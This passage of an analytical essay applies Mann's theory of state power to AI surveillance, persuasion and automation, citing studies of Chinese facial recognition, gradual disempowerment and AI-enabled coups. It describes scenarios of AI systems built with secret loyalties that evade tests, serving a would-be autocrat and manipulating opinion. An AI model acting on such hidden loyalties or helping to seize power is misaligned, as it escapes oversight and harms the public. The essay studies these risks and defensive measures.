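But Mann conceded that the extra rules that come with a state's longer reach make despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities, more likely even in democracies. His definition of despotic power as freedom from routine negotiation with *groups* helps to explain why. If a ministry writes a new rule for factories, an association of manufacturers will negotiate over it. A person stopped by police at a station has no such association to negotiate for them, and a minority may be too small or too unpopular for politicians to need its votes.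 Additional rules therefore let the state make more decisions about these people without negotiation.

Surveillance adds another way for infrastructural power to increase despotic power, one that doesn't depend on the number of rules. Being hard to find used to give some protection to people without bargaining power, as it probably did for the Jewish refugees who stayed off the Dutch registers. They could also gain bargaining power by meeting, marching and forming an organisation that officials had to deal with. If police can identify everyone at the first march, that organisation may never form, and officials would then have no such group to negotiate with.

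### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful evidence on whether this happens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments there buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it reduces later unrest. In GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, they found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to hold a boycott.

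To find the purchases, they collected 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

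They then compared prefectures, the administrative districts below the province, from one quarter to the next:

AI purchases next quarter = *β* × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as in wealth, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. *β* was about 0.20, so when unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases were only slightly higher just before an episode, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to past unrest.

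A factory closure might cause both unrest and a larger police budget, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people at home for reasons unrelated to police budgets. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, because on many days nobody was planning any. The researchers therefore combined 18 measures of local weather with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They used LASSO, a statistical procedure, to choose the combinations that predicted best, which limited their freedom to pick convenient ones. Purchases also rose after the unrest that these combinations predicted, with *β* between 0.35 and 0.38.

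It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places with a lot of unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people out has less effect where the police already own more AI:

unrest = *β*₁ × AI stock + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (weather × AI stock) + prefecture and quarter effects + controls + error

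"Weather" here means the unrest that the weather procedure predicts, and "AI stock" means everything the prefecture's public security agencies had bought by the end of the previous quarter. In the basic version, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the AI stock was average (*β*₂ = 0.92). Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less (*β*₃ = −0.23). An equivalent increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of weather by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, so the software seems to matter.

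Unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI is not close to random, and a prefecture that buys a lot of facial recognition may also have more informers, or officials who are better at buying off complaints. Beraja and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies did not have the same effect, so a general taste for new technology is unlikely to explain the result. Past unrest did not change how a place responded to the weather, and allowing for police hiring made almost no difference. These checks make it fairly likely that the technology reduced unrest. The size of the effect is less certain, since in the basic version the estimate of *β*₃ is only about twice its standard error.

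The data have other limits. GDELT relies on news reports, and China censors its news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats all showed a similar pattern even though some are more politically sensitive than others. The contracts also don't show how the police used the software. They may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected to be recognised. The main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of these contracts in Xinjiang, so it is a poor guide to the region where surveillance is most intense. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

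"AI-tocracy" argues that repression and innovation reinforce each other. Two years after winning a first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The firms were also more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts in such places came from other public bodies.

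In Mann's terms, the Chinese state wanted less unrest and became better at achieving it, so its infrastructural power increased. The effect on its despotic power is less clear. Street protest in China is not routine negotiation, so under a strict reading of Mann's definition, reducing it leaves despotic power unchanged. But protest is one of the few ways people outside the Communist Party can make officials give way, and officials who face less of it can act more freely. Mann's definition separates the two powers here partly because it excludes the irregular bargaining that surveillance reduces.

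### City platforms and the view from Beijing

All of these purchases were made before 2020, when facial recognition could match a face to a record but no software could discuss a case file. Newer accounts describe much more capable systems but lack comparable measurements of their effects. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, and that for the past fifteen years the government has concentrated on linking the data.

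In a city platform of the kind Weber describes, a camera or drone does a narrow task on the spot, such as picking a fugitive's face out of a crowd. It sends the result to a "city brain", which combines it with data from other cameras and city services. Police in a command centre see the combined data on a screen, and the software can suggest where and when to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. Language models have made archived footage easier to search. An officer can ask for a person in a green hoodie, and the system can search the past week's footage from hundreds of thousands of cameras.

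The computer company Lenovo introduced a platform in March 2025 that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Yichang and Wuyishan as its first two cities. People there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a system identifies everyone at a demonstration and blocks them from public transport for two days. Chinese police use the slogan "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and so far they do not let robots arrest anyone.

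Much of this is incomplete. Cities bought software from different firms, so police systems often don't work with those of other city services. Two groups of neighbouring provinces, one around Beijing and the other around Shanghai, have begun to share data. Together they have about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. News from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials before reaching Beijing.

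Those layers are one reason Beijing wants the platforms. A county official who hopes for promotion has an incentive to play down a riot and exaggerate a success. Weber argues that if leaders in Beijing can watch the streets themselves, local officials lose the chance to shape how events are reported. Mann's emperors faced the same problem, and a government that solved it would gain infrastructural power over its own staff before it gained any over the public. The Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh similarly strengthened the government's control over its staff by stopping officials from claiming villagers' wages.

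In India this helped the villagers. It could help people in China too, if it exposes a corrupt or brutal local official. But it might also deprive the central government of a useful excuse. Weber points out that China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these deflect anger from the leadership. Once people know that Beijing can see what happens in their town, they may ask why it does nothing.

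A digital system also does not stop local officials from pursuing their own interests. Weber says that a camera has no career to protect, but people with careers to protect can still change its records. During the pandemic, China gave people a colour-coded health status on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of some bank depositors red in 2022. The depositors had been trying to travel to protest about their frozen savings, and the red codes kept them away. The system had given the officials a new way to silence people whose complaints might embarrass them.

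Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo describe a system that relies more on negotiation in their book *Governing Digital China*. In an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*), they argued that command and control alone could not work because the government wants both a thriving digital economy and political stability. It needs technology firms as partners, and the firms need users. In a nationally representative survey, Stockmann and Luo found that the average Chinese internet user preferred less censorship and took steps to protect their privacy. When a platform becomes too controlled, some users look for another, and companies sometimes adjust to keep them.

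The bargaining that Stockmann and Luo found is good evidence that even a despotic state has to consider what people will tolerate. But their evidence comes from social media and the Social Credit System, and they collected it before and up to the pandemic. (They say that nobody could run such a survey in China now.) Such bargaining probably extends much less to policing, because users can often leave a platform whose censorship they dislike but can't choose which police cameras watch them.

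### Whether repression spoils the data

A more general objection is that surveillance may leave a dictator badly informed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could give dictatorships an advantage from concentrating information, which had been a handicap for them in the twentieth century. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make dictators' judgement worse. They argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their "own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

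Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, gives two reasons to doubt the claims made for data-driven authoritarianism. First, officials distort the figures that affect their careers, and a model trained on those figures will repeat the distortions. Second, models create feedback loops. If police patrol one district more heavily, they record more offences there, and the model sends more patrols to the same district. In a democracy, journalists and opposition parties may expose the mistake, but fewer people are free to do so in a dictatorship. Farrell admits that the 2022 essay made plausible claims with little proof.

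The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea, the "authoritarian data problem", in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves, so the training data contains few examples of what censors are looking for. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, and that its accuracy fell further in crises, when people say what they had been hiding.

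Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, since they had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved the model significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023) conclude in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that open debate in democracies provides training material for censors elsewhere. Data also flow the other way. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that the government supports, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. A model that learns Chinese from the internet therefore takes in a good deal of official opinion.

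The foreign data are an imperfect substitute because people in China use coded expressions that may not resemble anything on Western platforms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Still, Yang's result suggests that this problem has shrunk since his test. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text from many countries and are much better at working out what an unfamiliar phrase means. They would probably miss fewer veiled complaints than a model that had seen only Weibo, though they cannot recover opinions that nobody has written down.

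The finding that AI censors badly after repression is also compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest, because a frightened person can avoid criticising the government but can't easily change their face. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction between confirming a suspect's identity, which AI does well, and searching a whole population for people who might become dangerous.

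They argue that the search will always produce too many false alarms, because active dissidents are rare. The share of flagged people who are real threats is:

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of real threats in the population, *s* is the share of them that the system flags, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Suppose that ten people in a million are threats and the system is 99 per cent accurate for both groups. It flags all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If police lower the sensitivity to avoid this, they miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma and say that no amount of computing power can remove it.

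That goes too far, because better models might well reduce false alarms a great deal. If the false-alarm rate *f* falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the system flags about 100 harmless people in the million, and one flag in eleven is right. A police force could check all 110 or so people flagged. The arithmetic does not rule out such accuracy, but it may be unattainable for predicting who will protest, since people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

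The argument also assumes that false alarms harm the ruler. They do when they fall on people who can cause trouble. Frustration with pandemic controls, including arbitrary health codes, built up across Chinese society until thousands joined the "White Paper" protests of November 2022. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some protesters. Smaller protests over land seizures and unpaid wages continue, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

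In Xinjiang, mistakes have harmed the government much less. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers biometric, medical, electricity and phone data, mainly on the Uyghur minority. Its sensors are advanced, but investigators found that people were selected for detention by simple rules, and that some of the signs of danger were arbitrary. A government worried about false alarms would not have used such rules. Uyghurs are a small share of China's population and have few allies, so the state could detain large numbers of harmless people without having to retreat as it did in 2022. The calibration dilemma restrains a ruler much less when dealing with the marginal groups Mann had in mind.

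### The same tools in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) is the source of the description of the Xinjiang platform. In it, Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared the platform with five systems in other countries. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices such as punishing people in advance or weakening oversight. They expected these features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies.

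| System | What it does | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads car number plates for police, businesses and residents | Vague search records make audits ineffective; still expanding |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Scan passers-by for suspects | Wide discretion for operators and inconsistent procedures; still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often; the city closed it after audits |
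| Lavender, Israel (used in Gaza) | Recommends military targets | About 10 per cent of identifications wrong; analysts sometimes spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combines personal data to pick out people for police | Targets an ethnic minority; still expanding |
| Sfera, Moscow | Facial recognition in the metro, introduced for payments | Police used it to detain protesters; still expanding |

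Both kinds of country had these features, in different combinations. Data collected for one purpose were used for another, and human checks existed formally but had little effect. Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type alone does not explain these features.

Their method can't establish that the effects are the same. They chose types of systems that earlier work had linked to authoritarian practices, so finding such features in all six is not very surprising. They did not measure effects, and they left the study of features that might reduce the harm to later research. Leaving courts, elections and a free press out of the comparison also makes a surveillance van in London seem more similar to a surveillance turnstile in Moscow.

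Some details of the cases do suggest a difference. By 2022 the Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for protesting, and many past protesters reported that police arrested them preemptively before major holidays. Nothing in the British or American cases resembles this. In Amsterdam, officials published the results of the SlimmeCheck pilot, outsiders examined them, and the city abandoned the system because it performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled.

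Cameras in the Moscow metro helped police identify the Russian activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, in a ruling against mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards, but Russia had stopped recognising the court by then.

The American case is less reassuring. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and many belong to businesses and residents' associations, which own the data. Police can often search this data, and federal agencies have gotten around state limits on data sharing through informal arrangements. This is power "through" society in Mann's sense, because the state uses equipment that private groups paid for. Mann's account suggests that such arrangements also give society some influence over the state. A residents' association can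 cancel its contract, but the drivers who pass its camera are usually not members and have no say in that decision. Sania and colleagues found that having so many owners and users makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a misuse or to get the whole network shut down.

No specific law governs live facial recognition in Britain, and police operators largely decide when its use is proportionate. This is a small case of despotic power by Mann's definition, because nobody outside the police routinely has a say in the decision. Parliament could end this discretion with a statute, but so far it has not had to hear from the people most likely to be stopped.

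### Whether the two dimensions stay separate

The evidence supports Mann's distinction for well-organised groups in democracies. British and American police can now identify far more people than they could ten years ago, but their governments still have to bargain with parties, businesses and unions. None of these cases shows that surveillance has freed an elected government from that bargaining.

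The two powers are much harder to separate for people without an organisation behind them. If nobody will object afterwards, being able to find a person is most of what an official needs to act against them. Mann's table gives each state a single position, but the same state can be in different rows for different people. China gave way to protesters in its largest cities in 2022 but not to the Uyghurs. The Netherlands is a liberal democracy, but in the childcare benefits affair its tax authority treated thousands of parents as a despot might have.

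The boundary between these two classes of people can also move, and the amplifier reading has most difficulty with this. Trade unions and suffrage movements began as gatherings of people whom governments could safely ignore and became groups they had to negotiate with. If facial recognition reduces protest as much as Beraja and colleagues estimate, fewer gatherings will develop into such groups. A democracy could then continue all its routine negotiations with existing groups, while new groups found it harder to gain a place in them. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening in a democracy, and doing so would be difficult because the evidence would be organisations that never formed.

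## Whether rulers would still need officials, soldiers and taxpayers

Surveillance may stop new groups from becoming strong enough to bargain with, but governments have still had to deal with existing ones. AI could end that need too, which is the most serious objection to the amplifier reading. Writing, the telegraph and the railway made people more useful to the state. Each created work for clerks, operators or inspectors, and a government that wanted the benefits had to recruit these people and keep them reasonably content. AI may do the work itself. Rulers would then no longer need to exercise power "through" society, as Mann put it, and could become more despotic without changing the constitution.

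### Mann's two hypotheses

Mann hypothesised that states gain infrastructural power because central organisation is useful, and despotic power because society cannot control that organisation once it exists. Together, these hypotheses imply that despotism develops in two phases: "First function, then exploitation".

In the first phase, people hand over resources willingly because they get something back. Before there was much trade, early storehouses collected surpluses from farmers on different kinds of land and shared them out. A single command made an army better at defence and conquest. In the nineteenth century, Prussia and Japan used state finance and tariffs to catch up with countries that had industrialised earlier.

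The second phase is harder to explain, because people can foresee it. Mann cites the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who found that stateless societies took great care to stop their war leaders from becoming permanent rulers. Mann explains the second phase, at least for states built on conquest, by the new wealth the centre produces. It brings in booty, and it can force people to work harder in mines, on plantations and on irrigation works. No powerful group wants to lose its share of the wealth, so the central command survives, and it can then concentrate its resources against any one of the groups that supported it.

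In agrarian societies, forced labour was worthwhile only where many workers were in one place, because soldiers could not supervise every peasant. Elsewhere, rulers depended on local notables, so society always kept some control.

The second hypothesis leaves open how a group controls the centre. The group could withhold something the centre needs, such as taxes, labour or obedience, or it could vote or go to court. The amplifier reading assumes that AI leaves all of these methods roughly as they were, but withholding labour gives people less control over a state that can use machines instead.

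### Whether despotism has its own costs

Mann remarked in a parenthesis, without giving figures, that Britain mobilised more fully for the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. That would be reassuring here if true.

The economic historian Mark Harrison's figures in *The Economics of World War II* (1998), however, give no sign that Germany and the Soviet Union held back on military spending. At its wartime peak, this spending took about 55 per cent of national income in Britain, 61 per cent in the Soviet Union and 70 per cent in Germany. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the other two, so the remaining 39 per cent left people with very little to live on. These shares are an imperfect measure of what each state took from its own people, since Britain and the Soviet Union also received American supplies and Germany plundered the countries it occupied.

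When Mann was writing, many historians believed that Hitler had avoided full mobilisation early in the war for fear of discontent at home, but Richard Overy was already challenging this view. He pointed out that women made up more than a third of the German workforce in 1939, compared with about a quarter in Britain, so Britain was partly catching up when it recruited women.

Mann's remark more accurately describes *how* the two countries found workers. Britain conscripted unmarried women from the end of 1941, with broad public support. The Nazi leadership was reluctant to conscript German women and brought in foreigners instead. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion.

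So a government can replace consent with force on an enormous scale, and despotism does not reliably limit what it can mobilise. Both dictatorships also needed tens of millions of people to work and fight for them, yet did not have to answer to those people in any regular way. Needing people is therefore not enough to make a ruler accountable, but it remains an open question whether things would get worse if AI allowed rulers to do without them.

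### Two arguments that it would

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that things would get much worse if AI removed states' need for people. They think states serve people's interests partly because people control them explicitly, for example by voting, and partly because states can't function without people. They suspect the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state that didn't need people.

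States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later.

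AI could make rulers less dependent on officials, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue will come from them too, and the government will have less reason to invest in its people's skills. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that relies on them has to avoid treating the population they come from too badly. Neither constraint applies to an automated force. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, people may find it hard to use the law against the state without an AI system of their own.

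This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry may adopt AI because it is cheaper, or because rival countries have adopted it. It may also prefer software to officials because software doesn't take bribes or build up a following, provided it stays under control. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and to draft those laws. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and well looked after but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, they lose even their basic freedoms.

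The usual remedy for mass unemployment, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, might add to the problem. People would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying even more on the government's goodwill.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a version of the argument in which the change is faster and more deliberate. It observes that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce for them, and that these people can refuse. It then describes three ways AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect.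 Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

A coup of this kind would give a particular state elite despotic power in Mann's sense. Gradual disempowerment need not benefit any elite, because the people at the top might lose control too. Both arguments rest on two assumptions, that people's ability to refuse has restrained rulers and that AI can do the work they would refuse to do. These assumptions may hold for taxpayers but not for soldiers, or the reverse, so they are worth testing on each group.

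### Taxpayers

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from taxes on wages. If a third of workers refuse to pay, it loses 20. Now suppose that AI takes over much of the work and wage taxes bring in only 15 of the 100. The same refusal costs the government 5. In general:

loss = *W* × *r*

Here *W* is the revenue from taxing wages and *r* is the share of workers who refuse, assuming that they earn average wages.

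| Invented scenario | Total revenue | From wages | Loss if a third refuse | Loss if everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| AI replaces much of the work | 100 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| AI adds new revenue and wages stay the same | 400 | 60 | 20 (5 per cent of revenue) | 60 (15 per cent of revenue) |

Suppose the workers demand a reform that would cost the government 10 units. The government saves money by giving in if their refusal would cost it 20, and by holding out if their refusal would cost it 5. In the second scenario, a refusal by every worker in the country would cost less than a refusal by a third of them did before. In the third, nobody has become poorer, but the workers' leverage relative to the state's budget has fallen just as far, so rising living standards would not show that Kulveit and colleagues were wrong.

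The example probably understates the change. Employers deduct income tax before paying workers, so in practice most workers can refuse to pay it only by going on strike. In an economy that relies on human labor, a strike also reduces company profits and sales, and so the tax collected on both. In a largely automated economy, the state would still collect most of those profit and sales taxes during a strike.

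But somebody has to pay the other 85 units in the second scenario. If five AI companies paid 17 each, the government would lose more revenue from any one of them refusing to pay than from every worker refusing. The government would still have to bargain over revenue, but with far fewer people.

None of this has happened on a large scale yet. Personal income taxes and social security contributions still supply about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American national income has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century. It did so through electrification and the arrival of computers, which is a good reason not to assume that wages will collapse whenever machines improve. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly any job a displaced worker might move to.

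### The comparison with oil-rich states

Some governments have already drawn most of their revenue from sources that need few workers, such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states" to illustrate what could happen if AI made governments less dependent on taxpayers. A government funded by oil doesn't have to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can also use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy.

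Political scientists disagree about how well this theory fits the evidence. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some were dictatorships long before they found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals and, if anything, became less so.

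Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hides a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices rose. Oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after these changes. This pattern fits the theory better than Haber and Menaldo's reading does, because oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money.

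There is stronger evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. If AI revenue works the same way, it might at first help autocracies last longer, while democracies with strong institutions see little change for some time.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. A government might find AI revenue harder to capture, because it would come from companies that can lobby or move rather than out of the ground. But oil replaces only taxpayers. The Gulf monarchies still need police, soldiers and administrators, even if they recruit some of them abroad. Norway's experience is therefore weak evidence about a state that could do without officials and soldiers as well.

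### Officials and soldiers

In March 1920 a group of right-wing politicians and officers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called for a general strike. Workers cut off electricity, gas and transport in the capital. Civil servants in the ministries would not carry out Kapp's instructions, and officials at the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp had soldiers in the streets throughout, but he gave up after four days.

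Much of what those officials withheld from Kapp was paperwork, which is the kind of work AI does best. A new ruler with capable AI agents and the right passwords could probably draft decrees and make payments without civil servants, but would have more trouble running the power stations without their workers.

The episode also shows that people's freedom to refuse can help a coup. The government had first asked the army to defend it, but senior officers refused to send troops against other troops. An army that reliably followed lawful orders would have stopped Kapp on the first day.

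In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Half-hearted obedience is a form of resistance that is less dangerous for a soldier than open defiance, and software has no obvious equivalent unless somebody builds one in.

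Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through *n* people, any of whom can stop it, and each refuses with probability *q*. Then:

chance that the order goes through = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If an order needs all 20 people in a chain to comply and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, it goes through about 12 per cent of the time. If AI replaces all but three of them, it goes through about 73 per cent of the time, even though each of the three is as likely to refuse as before.

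In practice, one refusal seldom stops an order from being carried out. When the Chinese government sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other commanders. People also watch one another, so a single refusal may encourage many more or frighten everyone else into obeying. The formula therefore exaggerates the protection that large organisations give, but it is right that needing more people gives more protection, because a ruler can choose three people much more carefully than thousands.

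Governments still need large numbers of people. The IRS lost a large part of its workforce in 2025 and did fewer audits, and Chinese police still don't let robots arrest anyone. Office work is likely to be automated first, since AI agents already do a good deal of it. If so, a government could stop depending on many of its officials years before it could do without soldiers.

### Elections, courts and machines that refuse

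One reply is that economic usefulness doesn't guarantee political rights and isn't strictly necessary for them. People in democracies can get what they want by voting as well as by threatening to stop work. Politicians court pensioners for their votes, even though pensioners rarely strike, don't serve in the army and pay less tax than they did when they were working. Women in many countries won the vote without serving as soldiers. China is an obvious counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' account of South Korea and Taiwan, since it has educated hundreds of millions of workers without becoming a democracy.

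The reply is right about ordinary politics, but it is weaker when a ruler breaks the rules. An election removes a president only if officials and soldiers stop obeying the loser. Courts have no army to enforce their rulings, and the ruling against Yoon took effect because everyone from his guards to the ministries accepted it. Elections and courts are powerful partly because their results show many people at once whose orders are lawful. An official who might not dare to disobey alone can do so when a court has ruled and colleagues are likely to disobey too. If AI systems do these people's jobs, a court ruling can remove a ruler only if the systems also stop obeying him.

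Developers could try to build AI that obeys such rulings and refuses unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. In some ways this could work better than relying on people, because a machine can't be frightened or bribed and has no family to threaten. An AI that followed the law would also have defended the German government in 1920.

However, an AI system would have to recognise an unlawful order when it received one. The South Korean constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had acted unconstitutionally, but the soldiers had to decide what to do that night. An AI system could follow a simple rule, such as never preventing a legislature from meeting, which would have given the right answer in Seoul. But such rules cover only the abuses that somebody anticipated.

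Copies of one model are also likely to behave alike. In a human army, some soldiers refuse, others hesitate and others obey, so people plotting a coup can't count on everyone's obedience. If every unit runs the same model, nearly all of them will refuse or nearly all will obey, so refusal would be either a very strong safeguard or almost none. A government that controls the training could train the model not to refuse, and a secret loyalty built into the model would be present in every unit. Using models from several developers would help, as would letting the legislature and the courts inspect them, but a government planning a coup would have strong reasons to resist both.

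### People who control physical sites

AI also depends on people in ways its users seldom see. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and technicians and guards have access to the buildings. As AI takes over other work, the people who do what it can't become more important, because everything else stops when they stop working, so the electricity workers of Berlin would be in an even stronger position today.

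The technicians and guards a government still needed would be few, though, so they would be cheaper to win over. Suppose a government employs a million officials and soldiers at $50,000 a year each, for a total of $50 billion. If it could manage with 20,000 technicians and guards, it could pay each of them ten times as much and spend only $10 billion. They would then have much to lose if the government fell. Oil-rich rulers secure their armies' loyalty in much the same way. A small group with such leverage may well use it for its own benefit, and the rest of the population can't count on sharing in the gains.

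Human control of physical sites is probably the best short-term protection against the most extreme scenarios, because robots are still well behind software. A democracy could use the time this provides to decide which jobs people should keep even after machines can do them. A legislature might, for instance, require human crews for weapons or human officials at the central bank. Such a rule would reduce efficiency somewhat, and it would be much easier to pass while the government still needs those people.

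### Whether persuasion could replace bargaining

A ruler who still needs some people's cooperation might try to persuade them to give it. That might require only talking to them, whereas bargaining requires concessions such as higher wages or a seat in parliament.

In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat. Champion debaters moved it by about 8, even though they had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing. Of the people who had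 opposed the policy beforehand, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, while between 24 and 34 per cent did after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

AI also got people to act. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI increased the average gift to Save the Children by about 21 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizable effects on political behaviour. These findings matter because rulers need people to act as well as agree with them.

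The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and made it write messages as short as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate claims were not noticeably more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and people could barely tell when an AI or a human was giving them false information.

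But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A ruler would therefore have to keep persuading the same people, which would be easy for the AI but would take a good deal of those people's time.

Getting people to have the conversation may be the bigger obstacle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation,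 which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The two studies agree about how persuasive AI can be when someone discusses a policy with it, but differ in how often that happens. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had volunteered for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, while people using a chatbot in daily life mostly want help with something else. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument.

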